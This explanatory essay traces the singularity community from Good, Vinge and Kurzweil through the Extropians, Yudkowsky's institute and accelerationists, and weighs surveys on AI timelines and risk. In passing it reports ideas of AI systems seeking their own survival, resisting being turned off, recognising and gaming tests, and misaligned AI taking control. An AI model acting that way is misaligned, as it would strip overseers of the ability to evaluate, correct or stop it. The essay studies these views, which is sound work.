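# Orthodoxy and internal disagreement in the technological singularity community

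## What is the singularity community, and what would count as its orthodoxy?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than humans change the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee. Since the late 1980s, several loosely linked groups, mostly in the United States and online, have formed around the expectation that it is coming. Some members want to reach it as soon as possible, others think it will probably kill everyone, and a few have changed sides. Critics, including former members, have accused these groups of dogmatism, of practising a religion without admitting it, and of behaving like cults. Whether the accusations are fair depends on who belongs to the groups, what members mean by "singularity", and what counts as orthodoxy.

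### Three statements of the idea

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the earliest version in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the whole concept to that paper. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue, but it leaves open how quickly. People in the field call the stretch from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff", and describe it as fast if it takes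 days to months and slow if it takes years or decades.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more concerned with how such machines would affect forecasting. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. At that point "our old models must be discarded", and he could offer only analogies for what would follow. He said science-fiction writers had met this problem first, when their extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge quoted Good's passage but thought Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences": such a machine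 would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil came to the singularity from the history of technology. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined it as a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The reasoning depends on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns: evolution, with technology as its continuation, speeds up exponentially, because each stage uses the results of the stage before. Kurzweil put the rate of fundamental innovation at one doubling per decade. Take the rate of progress in 2000 as the unit, and count each decade of the twenty-first century at the rate it reaches by its end. The century then contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years' worth of progress, which fits Kurzweil's figure of about twenty thousand. (Continuous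 growth gives about 14,800, the same order of magnitude.)

Good described a mechanism, Vinge a limit on prediction and Kurzweil a trend, and a person can accept any one of these without the others. Brain–computer links could produce Vinge's limit without any self-redesigning machine. Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite, and he thinks people can already make "meaningful statements" about life after the singularity, which is more or less what Vinge denied. Kurzweil does use Good's mechanism to explain how the trend continues once unaided humans are too slow to keep up. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vinge included that condition when he quoted Good, but Kurzweil's quotation stops just before it. Much of the later dispute between optimists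 and pessimists is about that condition.

### From the Extropians to the accelerationists

Max More, a British-born philosopher, coined the word "Extropian" in 1988, and the Extropy Institute that he co-founded opened an email list in 1991. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a "loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who celebrated boundless growth. Extropianism was a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to move beyond their present form and limits. The singularity was one of many Extropian interests, and the glossary that More (2001) posted to the list also includes digital cash, mind uploading and colonies in space. By 1998, Extropians who admired Vinge's idea of the singularity were arguing in public with those who criticized it.

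Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined these discussions as a teenager, wanted to separate the singularity from Extropianism. A message by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), a pseudonymous member of the list, quotes his advice to avoid the word "Extropian" in publicity: "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". In 2000 Yudkowsky and two partners founded the Singularity Institute. *The Plan to Singularity*, his sketch of a complete route to superhuman intelligence, invited readers to join a separate Singularitarian mailing list. In 2001 he started another list, SL4, named after the top level of his scale for how much strange technology a person can contemplate calmly.

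At this stage Yudkowsky held something close to the view of today's accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it. Yudkowsky (2000) argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that humanity's best chance of survival was "creating the Singularity as fast as possible", partly because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology if nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. Within about a year he had begun to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence, and the institute turned from speeding up AI to making it safe.

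The next phase brought Kurzweil's much larger audience into contact with Yudkowsky's small one. Joshua Fox, a sympathiser of the institute, described it in his 2013 essay *The Singularity Wars*. In 2006 the institute and Kurzweil launched the annual Singularity Summit, which became the institute's main public event, although most speakers talked about whatever interested them. Kurzweil was then the driving force behind Singularity University, which was founded in 2008 and taught people about emerging technology. Yudkowsky called its activities "technoyay". Fox concluded that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity". One reader objected that the university would disagree, since helping people take advantage of accelerating change is singularity work in Kurzweil's sense.

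Yudkowsky meanwhile worked on LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning that opened in 2009. According to another reply to Fox, writing about high technology had not attracted enough people able to think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky set out to gather a community devoted to good thinking before returning to AI. The rationalist community grew up around the site. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, which became a major funder of work on AI risk. The two wings formally separated around the start of 2013. Singularity University bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand, and the institute, which had built a movement around the word, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

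People continued to use the word "singularity". The Reddit forum r/singularity, which dates from the late 2000s, has grown to millions of subscribers, who need only follow AI news. Effective accelerationism, the best-known accelerationist current, began on Twitter in 2022, largely in opposition to the rationalists and effective altruists and their warnings about AI.

Some of the same people appear in several of these groups, which is why the groups can look like a single movement. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Anders Sandberg had been on the Extropians' list and later spoke at the 2009 Summit, where Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were also on the programme. Some of the ties were weaker than they appear. Kurzweil sat on the Singularity Institute's board for several years up to 2010, but according to one of the replies to Fox, which relied on board minutes, a miscommunication meant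 that he did not know this for most of that time.

An argument from 2009 shows how much it matters who counts as part of the community. Ahead of that year's Summit, Mike Treder, a transhumanist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticised singularitarians for overconfidence in his essay *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009). In the comments, a supporter of the Singularity Institute protested that Treder had taken his definition from a text that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned. A second commenter answered that perhaps ten thousand times as many people had met the idea through Kurzweil as through the institute's forums, so the institute's change of view did not defend everyone else against the criticism. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, replied that most people seriously devoted to the idea held a more nuanced view than Kurzweil's.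 They may all have been right, because they were talking about different people. Any claim about what singularitarians believe therefore has to specify which people it covers. This is true whether or not critics are right to group these movements with several others under the label TESCREAL, a grouping that Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* disputes.

### Two meanings of "singularitarian"

The Extropian Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. According to an account preserved on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked Plus for "ownership of the word", got it, and redefined the term to require more than belief. From 2000, it meant someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end".

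The new meaning did not stay fixed. Kurzweil's 2005 book applies the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. By 2013 the LessWrong wiki entry *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, recorded that some people used it for anyone who predicts a singularity, and that Yudkowsky had suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The activist sense has also softened, from bringing the singularity about to making it go well. Someone who expects superintelligence and campaigns to halt its development, as Yudkowsky has done in the 2020s, easily fits the 1991 meaning but barely fits the one from 2000.

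Yudkowsky worried about orthodoxy from the start. He wrote that his principles "surely are not articles of faith" and that people could renounce most of them and still be Singularitarians. But he marked four as definitional. One of these was that the singularity is a natural event which people bring about through technology, and he recommended treating anyone who violated it as a poser. Members with a religious view of the singularity were welcome if they kept quiet about it. One stated purpose of the document was to make it easier to say what "Singularitarians believe". This looks like a movement drawing its boundaries, as every movement does, and deciding whether it amounts to orthodoxy requires a more exact test.

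### A test for orthodoxy

A premise is orthodox in a group if it meets three conditions: nearly all members hold it, they seldom argue for it among themselves, and they would lose something by denying it.

The conservation of energy is a neutral example of an orthodoxy. Practically all physicists accept it and rely on it in research papers without defending it. A person who denies it will struggle to get a hearing, and American patent examiners, who ordinarily do not ask inventors for a working model, can demand one for a perpetual-motion machine. So far as anyone can tell, this orthodoxy is also true. American geologists of the 1940s treated the fixed position of the continents as an orthodoxy in much the same way, and evidence from the sea floor later proved them wrong. Physics has no orthodoxy on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, because physicists argue about it constantly and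 no single view comes close to general acceptance.

Near-universal agreement is the easiest condition to check with a survey, but also the easiest to misread. People who think the singularity is nonsense rarely join a group devoted to it, so agreement within the group may reflect only who joined. In the extreme case, agreement follows from the definition of membership. Under Yudkowsky's wording of 2000, anyone who thought superhuman intelligence undesirable was not a Singularitarian, so surveying Singularitarians on that point would have been uninformative. Agreement is informative when it concerns premises that a member could reject and still belong.

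Silence about a premise is also ambiguous, because members may never have thought to doubt it, or may have debated it exhaustively ten years earlier in threads that are still online. One way to tell is to see how they respond when a newcomer asks about it. An argument, or a pointer to one, is better evidence that they have examined the premise than a rebuke is.

Orthodoxy also involves penalties for denying it, which can include losing funding, a job, access to a forum, or friends. Disagreement alone is not a penalty, and a dissenter who receives fifty sharp rebuttals but is invited to speak the following year has lost very little. The penalty also has to be for the denial itself rather than for bad manners or a bad argument, and outsiders often cannot tell which it was for.

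One commenter on Treder's essay used the word "dogma" for the Singularity Institute's assumption that intelligence alone is enough to drive self-improvement. The comment identifies a possible orthodox premise but doesn't show that it meets any of the three conditions. Treder attacked singularitarians in the essay, but he still thought it reasonable to expect some intelligence-driven discontinuity, probably before the end of the century. Because even a critic from a neighbouring camp shared that expectation, it is a better place to look for orthodoxy than the points he and the institute disputed.

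### Four charges that people run together

Within a few paragraphs, Treder suggested that singularitarians lacked rigour, endorsed an unprovable proposition, held beliefs with "obvious parallels" to those of Christian millenarians, and were naive to think they could make a singularity friendly. Other critics also use the word "cult". These are at least four separate charges, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

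The simplest criticism is that the believers are wrong, which depends on how the world turns out. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Because he gave a date and a degree of confidence, the mistake counts against his forecasting but hardly against his open-mindedness.

Dogmatism is about how a person holds a belief, particularly whether any evidence would change it, so even a true belief can be dogmatic. Vinge does fairly well by this standard because he described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because no one could automate design, and no machine would ever wake up. Kurzweil is harder to classify because he published dated forecasts that events can refute, but also called the implications of accelerating returns "obvious"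 and explained other people's resistance by saying that he had taken forty years to see them himself.

People who call the belief religious are making a claim about its content and what it does for believers. They may point to its promise of deliverance from death, or to the conviction that a sudden and total transformation of the world is near, which scholars call millenarianism. A forecast with these features can still be correct, and people can hold it tentatively. Defenders often respond by rebutting a charge of dogmatism or coercion instead. An early draft of the Alignment Forum's entry on singularitarianism describes them as arguing that the movement is not a religion because it has no authoritarian dogma and no penalties for unbelievers. Those are good replies to that charge, but they do not address the resemblance between living indefinitely after the singularity and living forever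 in heaven.

In its narrower meaning, "cult" refers to a high-control group, which governs its members' work, relationships and beliefs and makes it hard to leave. The charge concerns conduct much more than doctrine, so a group with sound science could qualify. Readers of a bestseller or subscribers to a Reddit forum could not, because nobody is in a position to control them, but a shared house or a small employer might. Anyone making the accusation therefore needs to specify a group and a period. The accusation is about as old as the movement. In September 2000, a member of the Extropians' list joked that believers in the singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. Authority is relevant to the charge, but a founder's own word is weak evidence about it. Testimony from people who worked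 or lived in a group, and from those who left, is much stronger.

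## Which premises do members share, and how widely?

People who expect a singularity rarely set out everything they assume, and critics who attack "the singularity" often have different parts of it in mind. The expectation combines five claims:

1. Minds are physical processes, so a machine could in principle do anything a human mind does.
2. People will build AI of roughly human ability within decades.
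3. Far greater intelligence will follow soon after that.
4. Its arrival will transform nearly everything.
5. People can affect how the transformation turns out, and they ought to try.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. An economist might expect human-level AI by 2040 but no intelligence explosion afterwards. Because each claim depends on the earlier ones, someone who gives each of the first four a 90% probability, assuming the ones before it are true, gives all four together only about 66% (0.9⁴). A group could therefore agree almost completely on every step and still have good reason to be unsure of the conclusion.

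The early texts emphasize different premises from the list. Good argued that human-level machines would lead to far more intelligent ones, while Vinge predicted a date and a complete break with the past. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* added a duty to act and ruled out supernatural versions by calling the singularity a natural event. The Extropians had earlier accepted members who doubted the singularity.

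Of the premises on the list, the duty to steer has changed the most. Yudkowsky once thought it meant hurrying the development of advanced AI and now thinks it means stopping that development. He and the accelerationists still both believe that decisions people make now will make an enormous difference.

### Kevin Kelly's "orthodoxy"

Kelly (2017), who helped found *WIRED* magazine, drew up a similar list as a critic in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He was replying to people who asked after his talks whether superintelligent computers would take their jobs and drive humanity extinct. He noted that nine leading figures on a conference panel had all agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. He thought the scenario rested on five assumptions without evidence, which he called an "orthodoxy" and answered with five "heresies".

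| Assumption | Kelly's "heresy" |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials |
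| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly's objection to silicon is weaker than his heading suggests. Believers usually start from universal computation, the principle that any computer above a modest threshold can perform any computation that another can. They conclude that if thinking is computation, silicon can think. Kelly replies that the principle holds only with unlimited memory and time. In practice, a different material might run the same process far too slowly to be useful, and the most practical way to get humanlike thought may be to use something close to brain tissue. He adds that it would then be easier to make a human. This practical objection counts more against copying human minds than against building powerful ones.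 Good's argument requires a machine that is very good at designing machines, whether or not it thinks like a person.

Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember the location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than people. Good's definition largely avoids this problem because an ultraintelligent machine must surpass every human at every intellectual activity, so it doesn't matter how the activities are weighted. Kelly's answer, taken from engineering, is that nothing can be the best at everything, so no single system will outperform people at everything they do. The two sides then disagree about whether such trade-offs matter anywhere near the human level, which experience with real machines can settle.

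Kelly's point about limits is weaker. He observes that no other physical quantity is infinite, but a limit helps his case only if it lies close to human ability. He asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum but gives no reason to think that they are. Kurzweil, the best-known believer, also didn't hold the assumption that Kelly attributed to believers. When Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves by levels, and that each new level requires exponentially more computation and complexity. On this view, exponentially growing effort produces steady progress, which was enough for Kurzweil to stay comfortable with his date of 2029.

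Kelly also wrote that there was no evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence by any measure, but this is out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. It has found that this length doubles every few months on a set of mostly software tasks. Kelly could fairly answer that software work is only one kind of thinking.

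Kelly's last heresy, his rejection of "thinkism", has held up better. Thinkism is his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that cells take time to grow, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He doesn't doubt that advanced AI would speed up science, but he disputes how fast and how completely the world would change.

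The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had listed the movement's dogmas years before Kelly did. Kelly's list is a useful guide to what a believer might assume, but his evidence that people hold these assumptions comes from one panel and his own conversations. Surveys are a better test, although they cover only part of the community.

### Who fills in the surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from LessWrong, where volunteers have run a census in most years since 2009. The latest census with published results, for 2024, had 279 respondents, down from 558 in 2023 and a peak of 3,083 in 2016. Another census closed in January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys* index listed no results for it by mid-2026.

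Anyone can take the census, but regular users are the most likely to. About 52% of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier one, and 27% had written at least one post that the site put on its front page. The organiser called the second figure an obvious selection effect, because few users have written such a post. Not all respondents are preoccupied with AI. When asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, 24% said yes, 29% "sorta" and 47% no.

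*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put three questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. The organiser suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, and that the movement as a whole expects slower progress than the voters did. In February 2026, attendees at an invitation-only summit for AI safety leaders answered a survey, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. One researcher complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them essays by leading proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who believe in it, but thought the essays had less influence than the critic supposed.

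None of these surveys sampled accelerationists, readers of Kurzweil or subscribers to r/singularity. The figures therefore describe rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, who are only part of the singularity community.

### Is the mind a physical process?

The LessWrong census gives only indirect evidence on whether members think computers could host minds. In 2024, 64% of respondents described themselves as atheist and not spiritual, 14% as atheist but spiritual, and 11% as agnostic, compared with 67%, 10% and 14% in 2023. The median probability given to anything supernatural was 0.1% in 2024, and three quarters of respondents put it at 5% or less. People with these views are unlikely to believe in a soul that a machine would lack. Three quarters also gave at least a 2% chance that we live in a simulation. If they meant a computer simulation, they think it at least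 possible that computers could host minds.

Respondents disagree much more about cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that future technology will revive them. In both years, only 5% had signed up. In 2024, 30% did not want to, 36% were still considering it, and 25% wanted to but hadn't got round to it or couldn't where they lived. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of working. Cryonics is clearly not a requirement for membership, though outsiders often associate it with this community.

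*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts that included a more direct question. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about ten were AI safety researchers. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that some present or future AIs may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. This is a stronger claim than that machines can do intellectual work. Among these experts, who were largely from outside the community, 57% agreed with it and 21% disagreed. The safety researchers' average rating was 4.29, compared with 3.29 for the academics.

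### When do members expect it?

Surveys of two outside groups offer a useful comparison for the community's predicted dates. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) covers machine-learning researchers in general, who were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that polls AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in early results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. LEAP respondents put more effort into their answers than voters in a forum poll. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote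 more than 460,000 words of reasons over three rounds. The panel's newest dates are in the institute's June 2026 update, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines".

| Respondents | Event | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 (201 answers) | Singularity | 2040 | 2032–2060 |
| LessWrong census, 2023 (397) | Singularity | 2040 | 2033–2060 |
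| LessWrong census, 2023 (425) | AI does the intellectual tasks of human experts | 2030 | 2026–2035 |
| *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, late 2025 | Singularity | 2038.5 | |
| *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, late 2025 | AI does the intellectual tasks of human experts | 2035 | |
| AI safety summit, February 2026 (59) | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply | 2033 | 2031–2036 |
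| AI Impacts, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 | |
| Outside panel, spring 2026: experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | |
| Outside panel, spring 2026: superforecasters | The same | 2047 | |

Predicted dates on LessWrong vary widely, and a quarter of those who answered in 2024 expected the singularity in 2060 or later. The organiser asked, "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?", which has no good answer for someone who expects no singularity. The responses therefore show disagreement about the date among people who named a year, but they can't show how many members think it will never occur.

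The number of people who skipped the question gives a rough idea of how many that might be. Later in the 2024 census, 242 people guessed the number of railway stations in Tokyo, which hardly any of them can have known, but only 201 gave a usable year for the singularity. So at least 41 people, about one in six of those who guessed about Tokyo, would not or could not date the singularity. Some may reject the idea, and others may just find it too vague to date. In 2023, 70 more people guessed the weight of a Mars rover than dated the singularity. That year 425 people gave a date for AI that matches human experts, so most of the reluctance seems to come from dating advanced AI at all, and less from the word "singularity".

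The Effective Altruism Forum polls did better, because voters could choose "later" than 2300 or "never". The medians of 2035 and 2038.5 therefore mean that at least half the voters expected each event by about then. They don't show how many chose "never", since a third of the voters could have done so without changing the median. The most thorough sceptic in the thread refused to give a median year. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at well under 1 in 10,000, and asked for evidence that anyone had ever predicted the solution of a basic research problem. He drew random numbers for the wait, got 133 years and then 58, and said he had no way to choose between them. Yet he accepted most of the premises behind the timetable he rejected, and thought that if science keeps progressing as it has, people will almost inevitably build such an AI eventually.

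The summit's attendees agree much more closely. Their 59 median dates ran from 2027 to 2045, so even the latest was earlier than the median outside expert's date for a comparable event. The definitions differ, however. The outside panel's definition covered only mainly non-physical work, which should make the date earlier, but it required AI to beat strong professionals in every such occupation, which makes the date later. Several attendees said that including physical work had made their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

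The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In its 2022 report, AI Impacts noted that an earlier survey had produced much later dates when it asked about the full automation of labour, a conceptually similar event. The organisation's next survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, had the same problem on a larger scale, giving 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Depending on the question, the same experts' forecasts can look close to the singularity community's or far later. The institute asked the outside panel for a date on the assumption that the event comes this century, so its question presupposes the event, as the LessWrong question does.

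Most median forecasts for human-level AI from outside the community fall within a few decades. Community members expect it sooner, and their leaders agree unusually closely with one another.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Outsiders would call Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, one of the most certain people in the community. Yet in forecasts that he and a colleague at the AI Futures Project published for the arrival of superintelligence, his 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was 2195, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it arrives after 2195 or never.

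### What happens after human-level AI?

The surveys are worst at measuring how quickly members expect a singularity to follow human-level AI, though this premise makes a singularity more than a forecast about automation. The gap between median dates gives a rough estimate. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, the median date for the singularity was ten years after the one for AI that matches experts, and on the Forum the gap was three and a half years. But subtracting one median from another can mislead. The Forum's organiser also asked when the world would "get crazy", and the medians suggested that voters expected this about a year after human-level AI. When he compared each voter's own answers, the gap was about three years.

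Voters also pictured different events. The organiser allowed "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, faster-than-exponential growth or explosive economic growth. One voter took it to mean physical resources doubling every year or less, and expected that to come later because robots would take years to develop after AI matched people. "Crazy" could mean anything from unemployment above 20% in most countries to a loss of confidence in what is true. A person could vote for an early date on both polls without expecting a machine to redesign itself.

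There is good evidence that these groups expect large changes soon after human-level AI, but little direct evidence about how many expect an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion, and none of the surveys here included questions about those assumptions.

### Can people steer, and how badly could it go?

The summit survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with half the answers between 14% and 50%. No answer was below 5% or above 95%. All of these leaders therefore think that a disaster is a real possibility and that it is avoidable, which is close to a shared premise.

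The 25% is not the chance that everyone dies. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% and said that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future shaped by human preferences as disempowerment, even if today's humans were gone. Unclear questions can also badly distort survey results. In the LessWrong census, the median probability of a global catastrophe fell from 65% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, after the organiser had "fixed" the question. Many people in 2023 were probably giving the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe, since subtracting 65% from 100% gives 35%, close to the 2024 figure.

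Attendees agreed much less about what to do. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that made the field famous, AI systems with the wrong goals taking control. Nearly all of that leaning came from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. When attendees could choose up to three fields that most needed more money, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. They preferred advocacy and policy.

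An older survey found the same mixture. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The medians were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ran from about 2% to 98%. The respondent who gave the lowest answer added that it should not suggest doubt about the technology, and put the chance of human-level AI arriving at about 94%. Bensinger warned that people with strong views might have been more likely to reply, and that respondents might have leaned towards his own opinion, since he worked at MIRI and many knew he rated the danger highly.

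Outsiders give lower estimates. The median machine-learning researcher in the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. In a forecasting exercise that METR published in 2025, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.15%, less than a hundredth of the summit's median for a broader question. Superforecasters earned the name mainly on geopolitical questions, so their record is only partly relevant, but the gap between the two medians is too large for wording alone to explain.

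In Field's survey, 42% of all respondents agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers rejected both statements, with average scores of 1.86 and 1.57 out of 5. They disagreed most strongly with the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which averaged 1.29 among them and 2.93 among academics. All of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so only seven of them seem to have answered, most of them from one fellowship programme. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed with the statement about turning AIs off, and none agreed.

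The same seven were lukewarm about the claim that existing machine-learning methods can produce human-level AI, averaging 3.57 compared with 2.40 for academics. Many of the academics had not encountered the arguments that safety researchers find persuasive. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Respondents who were more familiar with the arguments tended to be more concerned, which could equally be because the arguments convince people who study them or because people already worried about AI are the ones who study them.

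### Shared reading and the appearance of consensus

LessWrong readers share an unusual amount of reading. In 2024, 41% of census respondents had read all or nearly all of the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and 64% had read at least half. The figures for 2023 were 38% and 59%. Only 3% had never heard of the Sequences. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel was also the most common way people discovered the site. This shared reading gives members a common vocabulary and set of arguments, though people who disliked the first few essays are unlikely to have read the rest or stayed to fill in a census.

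Some members worry that LessWrong is an echo chamber. This was a common reply when the organiser of the 2023 census asked for the worst thing about the site, as were arrogance and the amount of AI content, which was also a common reply for the best thing. He listed the common replies from memory after reading all the answers, so the number of people who made the echo chamber complaint is unknown. In the 2024 census, 36% of respondents felt very comfortable "speaking truth against social pressure" and another half felt fairly comfortable, but the organiser did not believe this result.

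Members seem unsure how much they agree. CaML, a research group, started a series of polls in 2026 because people it spoke to had very different ideas of where the field stood. For the July round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) recruited a panel of 14 researchers and then opened the questions to forum readers. According to CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, the panel rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale. Topics included whether current AIs can suffer, whether tests will become useless as models learn to recognise them, and whether most evidence of misaligned AI is really role-play. The questions that people in this field identify as controversial tend to assume that advanced AI is coming. One July statement begins, "If animals continue to exist in a post-AGI world", and the earlier round, CaML's *Community Polls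 on Alignment Controversies*, asked about the stability of "partially aligned transformative AIs".

One forum member declined to take part in the July polls because the terms were too loose. Depending on the definition, he could imagine "post-AGI" as already achieved or as something that would never happen, and his answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement. An organiser replied that they would try to be more specific in future, but that precise questions might put people off answering.

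Insiders can also overestimate agreement. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of permanent, drastic harm from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. In his survey four years later, 11 of the 19 respondents who best matched that description (58%) did so. He thought that opinion had probably shifted in the meantime and that his original claim had probably also been too confident.

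## How did early members challenge Vinge's idea?

Members argued publicly about several of these premises long before anyone surveyed the community. The fullest early argument took place in 1998 on the Extropians' email list. Robin Hanson, then doing health-policy research at Berkeley, organised it because he thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it critically (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). He therefore asked 34 people to comment on a single version, Vinge's. In his notice to the list, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), he gave each of them up to 1,500 words and invited everyone else to join in afterwards.

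The invitations went to I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Hal Varian and Kevin Kelly, who attacked the idea as an orthodoxy nineteen years later. None of these five commented, but thirteen other people did, including Hanson, and many of them were regulars in Extropian discussions. Vinge answered each comment, and the list then debated the subject for two weeks, starting on 6 September.

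### Is the future beyond the singularity unknowable?

The claim that drew most fire was Vinge's "opaque wall across the future". The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that people were using one word for three separate claims. His comment is one of eight that More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of transhumanist writing. The three claims are:

- **Verticality:** at some point technology develops extremely fast.
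- **Superintelligence:** people create artificial intelligence beyond the human level.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. Bostrom doubted unpredictability even if the other two held, because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not just scarce. If that were so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what effect an action would have. Anyone who thinks people ought to steer the transition therefore has to reject the strong form of Vinge's claim that the future is unpredictable.

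Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that the values its makers chose for it would determine what it did with the matter it reached. He allowed that the makers might give it the wrong values by accident, but only if they made "a serious mistake". He spent little time on that possibility, which later became the community's main worry.

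Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and already know a good deal about how minds work. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, was willing to accept an even wider gap, like the one between insects and people. Butterflies have no idea what a person is, but they avoid people quite successfully, and lice benefit from people. Humans might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that mattered to humans.

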